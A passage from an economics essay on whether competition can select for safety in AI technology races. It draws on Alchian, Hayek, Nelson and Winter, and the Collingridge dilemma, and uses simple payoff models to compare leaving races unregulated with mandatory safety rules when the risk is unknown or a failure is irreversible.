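Success is weak evidence when luck plays a large part. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins until the two players in each pair are level again. At one toss per second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A century-old company may owe its survival to similar luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many companies started out. Alchian adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than to the careful.

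Technology races provide few trials, so their results can mislead. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work but has a 40% chance of a setback. An unsafe industry would earn as much as a safe one if two-thirds of its projects avoided a setback, but only 60% do. Someone who knew the speed difference and counted the unsafe projects that avoided a setback would wrongly rank unsafe work above safe work 38% of the time after ten projects and 9% of the time after a hundred.

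Companies make thousands of small decisions about safety, and competition can test many of them. That is a good reason to leave the format of a checklist or the order of two routine tests to the companies. The same reasoning doesn't apply to precautions against rare disasters, because a company can drop them for years without noticing any difference.

### Failures that others can see

Alchian says that people can learn from a trial only if they can classify it as a success or a failure. When harm is delayed, they can't classify the trial correctly until much later. Suppose 1% of companies adopt a profitable shortcut, and the ratio of companies that use it to companies that don't doubles every year. After ten years, 91% will be using it. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the first evidence against the shortcut will arrive when almost the whole industry depends on it.

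Hayek would reply that officials couldn't have foreseen the harm either, and that we use competition because its results are unpredictable. But *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that because competition to innovate has unpredictable consequences, its contribution to the common good is ambiguous. Competition can reveal that customers will buy a product long before anyone finds out how it affects them.

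### Conditions that change

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* appeared in 1982, raised a problem for Friedman's argument. As Blume and Easley report, they pointed out that the most profitable way of making decisions may change with the state of the market, so a practice that won under last year's conditions may be wrong for this year's.

In Blume and Easley's model, firms pay for production out of past earnings, and under reasonable conditions only profit maximisers survive, as Friedman expected. But as the successful firms grow, they produce more, which changes prices and therefore which firms are most profitable. The economy can cycle without ever settling down, and in one of their examples it permanently produces less than it could. Outside investors don't reliably solve this, because those with mistaken beliefs can grow richer and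 keep bad firms in business.

Firms also change slowly. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, explains that large companies mostly follow routines and standard procedures rather than working out the best choice case by case. Winter had tested Friedman's claim in a doctoral dissertation with simple models of an industry, and found that it depended on several assumptions Friedman never mentioned. Winter (2008), in *Competition and Selection*, similarly explains that economists can prove versions of the slogan that firms must maximise profit or die, but only from strong assumptions.

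Hayek saw change as the main reason for having markets, because competition reveals temporary, local circumstances that no central office could keep up with. His argument is convincing when prices reflect the change, as they do when a harvest fails, but no price reflects the risk of a new generation of technology before an accident. At a speed of 1.5, skipping precautions is advantageous when the setback probability is 0.2, because q is then 1.2. If the next generation raises the probability to 0.5, q falls to 0.75, and companies that still skip precautions will learn of the change only from the setbacks.

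### Getting stuck

An industry can settle on the worse of two practices even with many trials, visible failures and stable conditions. Alchian describes a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

The same problem arises in the early race. The first developer to become safe in an unsafe industry earns nothing, so developers who copy successful rivals won't follow it. Chance events early on may therefore matter a great deal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* suggests that they matter more in AI, because companies can change and scale up their systems so quickly that small differences in incentives or regulation may have large and lasting effects.

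Hayek's standard still applies, because a better outcome is no use if nobody can reach it. A legal requirement might get an industry across the dip by making everyone change at once, but the regulator has to know which change to require and when to require it.

### Regulating early or late

David Collingridge described the problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people see the need, change is slow and expensive.

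Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, other technologies had come to depend on the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political obstacle, which is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and resist control.

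The dilemma is as much a problem for competition as for regulators, though people often cite it as a reason for regulators to wait. Companies can't foresee distant harms either, and a company that discovers one late can't afford to give up the technology alone. Competition has an advantage early on, when different companies can try different things, but a regulator has the advantage later, when the whole industry needs to change direction together.

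Collingridge proposed a way out, but many who cite him neglect it, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. If we can't predict mistakes, we should make decisions whose mistakes we can find quickly and undo cheaply. That means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones.

Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that without some ability to predict, nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. Complete ignorance would justify choosing at random. With a little knowledge, it makes sense to pursue a variety of options, including some that are easy to reverse. Croy also thinks a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the rush to be first in a market. Competitors in a technology race are in that kind of rush, so the exception would almost always apply to them. Keeping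 options open takes time, so it is one of the precautions they have a reason to skip.

### From a dilemma zone to a rule

The weaknesses of competition don't by themselves justify regulation. Before a government enforces safety on the grounds that a race lies in the dilemma zone, somebody has to establish that it does, and Han and colleagues cite Collingridge to explain why regulators rarely know the risk and speed early on. The regulator must also make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the market, and it has incentive problems of its own.

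The rule must also cover every developer. Suppose it covers one of two developers and the other works abroad. The covered developer earns nothing and the other earns 2q. The rule moves the prize abroad but leaves the average payoff at q, the same as if both were unsafe. This holds for any number of developers.

The outcome is better when few developers escape the rule and developers compete in many separate races. If q is 0.6 and one developer in ten is beyond the law's reach, the average payoff is 0.92 when developers race in pairs and 0.84 when they race in fives, compared with 0.6 if everyone is unsafe. A government can also bar unsafe products from its own market. At the same q, a lone unsafe developer in a race between two earns 1.2, instead of the 1 it would earn by being safe. It would do better to be safe if exclusion were certain and took away more than a sixth of the prize.

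### A decision under ignorance

Suppose a regulator knows how much faster unsafe work is but not how risky it is, so it treats every setback probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can leave an early race between two developers unregulated or make safety mandatory for both. The calculation below counts only developers' payoffs, in units of what a safe developer earns when all are safe. It assumes that enforcement is free and complete, and that an unregulated industry reaches the outcome that imitation selects.

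Mandatory safety yields 1 whatever the risk. If the regulator leaves the race alone, there are two cases:

- When p_r is below 1 − 1/(3s), developers end up unsafe and earn s(1 − p_r). This falls in a straight line from s, when there is no risk, to 1/3 at the boundary. The average over this range is (s + 1/3)/2. Multiplying by the width of the range gives s/2 − 1/(18s).
- When p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers end up safe and earn 1. This range has a width of 1/(3s), so it contributes 1/(3s).

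Adding the two gives the average payoff from leaving the race alone:

s/2 + 5/(18s)

This is less than 1 when 9s² − 18s + 5 < 0, which for speeds above 1 means s < 5/3. A regulator who knew the risk exactly would require safety only when p_r > 1 − 1/s, and the average would then be s/2 + 1/(2s).

| Speed of unsafe work | Leave alone | Mandatory safety | Full knowledge of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
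| 1.1 | 0.803 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.935 | 1 | 1.083 |
| 1.67 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.133 |
| 2 | 1.139 | 1 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 1.593 | 1 | 1.667 |

So at a speed of 1.5, a regulator who knows nothing about the risk should require safety, as long as enforcement costs less than 0.065 per developer. Blanket regulation is almost as good as regulating with full knowledge of the risk when cutting corners saves little time. If it saves a lot, not regulating is better, because developers gain more when the risk is low and can't lose more than everything when it is high.

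Other people can lose more than that, so the advantage of leaving fast races alone is easily lost. At a speed of 2, it disappears if outsiders lose just 0.4 per developer in each disaster. Benefits to outsiders that grow with speed would increase the advantage.

The answer also depends on how we define ignorance. Treating all probabilities of ruin as equally likely makes the average chance of ruin one half, which is far too high for most products. If the regulator could rule out probabilities above two-thirds, the two policies would do equally well at a speed of 1.5, and if it could rule out more, leaving the race alone would be better.

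Two other changes favour mandatory safety. If each race has five developers drawn from a large population, imitation selects safety less often. Leaving the developers alone then yields only 0.81 at a speed of 1.5, and mandatory safety is better at any speed below about 1.91. If an industry starts out unsafe and stays unsafe for the whole period of interest, even at high risk, leaving it alone yields s/2, so mandatory safety is better at any speed below 2.

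Suppose a regulator decides case by case whether to require safety in races between two developers at a speed of 1.5, and correctly judges which choice gives the higher payoff with probability a, whatever the true risk. Wrongly requiring safety loses 0.083 on average over all risks, and wrongly allowing unsafe work loses 0.148. Case-by-case decisions therefore beat mandatory safety for everyone only if a is above 64%. They beat leaving the race alone if a is above 36%, so even deciding by coin toss would be better than no regulation. Real regulators probably make most of their mistakes near the boundary, where mistakes lose little, so they may not need to be right as often. Their salaries and the delays they cause would raise the required accuracy again.

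### When a trial can be the last

At a speed of 1.5, knowing the risk would raise the average payoff from 1 to 1.083, which is a reason to experiment. Suppose the only way to learn the risk is to let companies race freely for a while, after which the regulator makes the right decision. This is better than mandatory safety from the start if the regulator learns the risk within the first 56% of the period. If learning takes a fifth of the period, the average payoff is about 1.05. The regulator must still be able to act on what it learns, and Collingridge gives us reason to doubt that it can.

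Now suppose a disaster during the experiment could end everyone's income for good. A 6% chance of that would cancel the whole gain, even if we count only the developers.

Alchian wrote that in a changing environment, "Trial and error becomes survival or death." He was describing individual firms. A firm that dies can't learn from its error, but the economy can still adapt because other firms survive and do something else. Selection can't work this way if one company's failure destroys the whole industry or much more, because no firms would be left to copy the careful ones.

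Irreversible disasters also distort the record. Suppose every project carries a 1% chance of one. The chance of getting through 100 projects without a disaster is 37%, and anyone who does will see 100 successes and no failures, the same record a risk-free technology would produce.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help, because gathering it means running the projects that might cause a disaster. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per project is below one in a thousand, we would need about 3,000 projects without a disaster. But if the risk were exactly one in a thousand, that many projects would have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

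Caution can also do permanent damage, since patients can die waiting for a delayed drug. But regulators can discover that mistake and approve the next drug sooner, provided that somebody is counting the deaths from delay.

Where a failure could be final, we have to learn from failures that can't spread, such as those in closed tests or in Collingridge's small units. This works if the danger appears at small scale. Some dangers appear only once a technology is powerful or in use everywhere, and we would learn very little about those from a safe trial.
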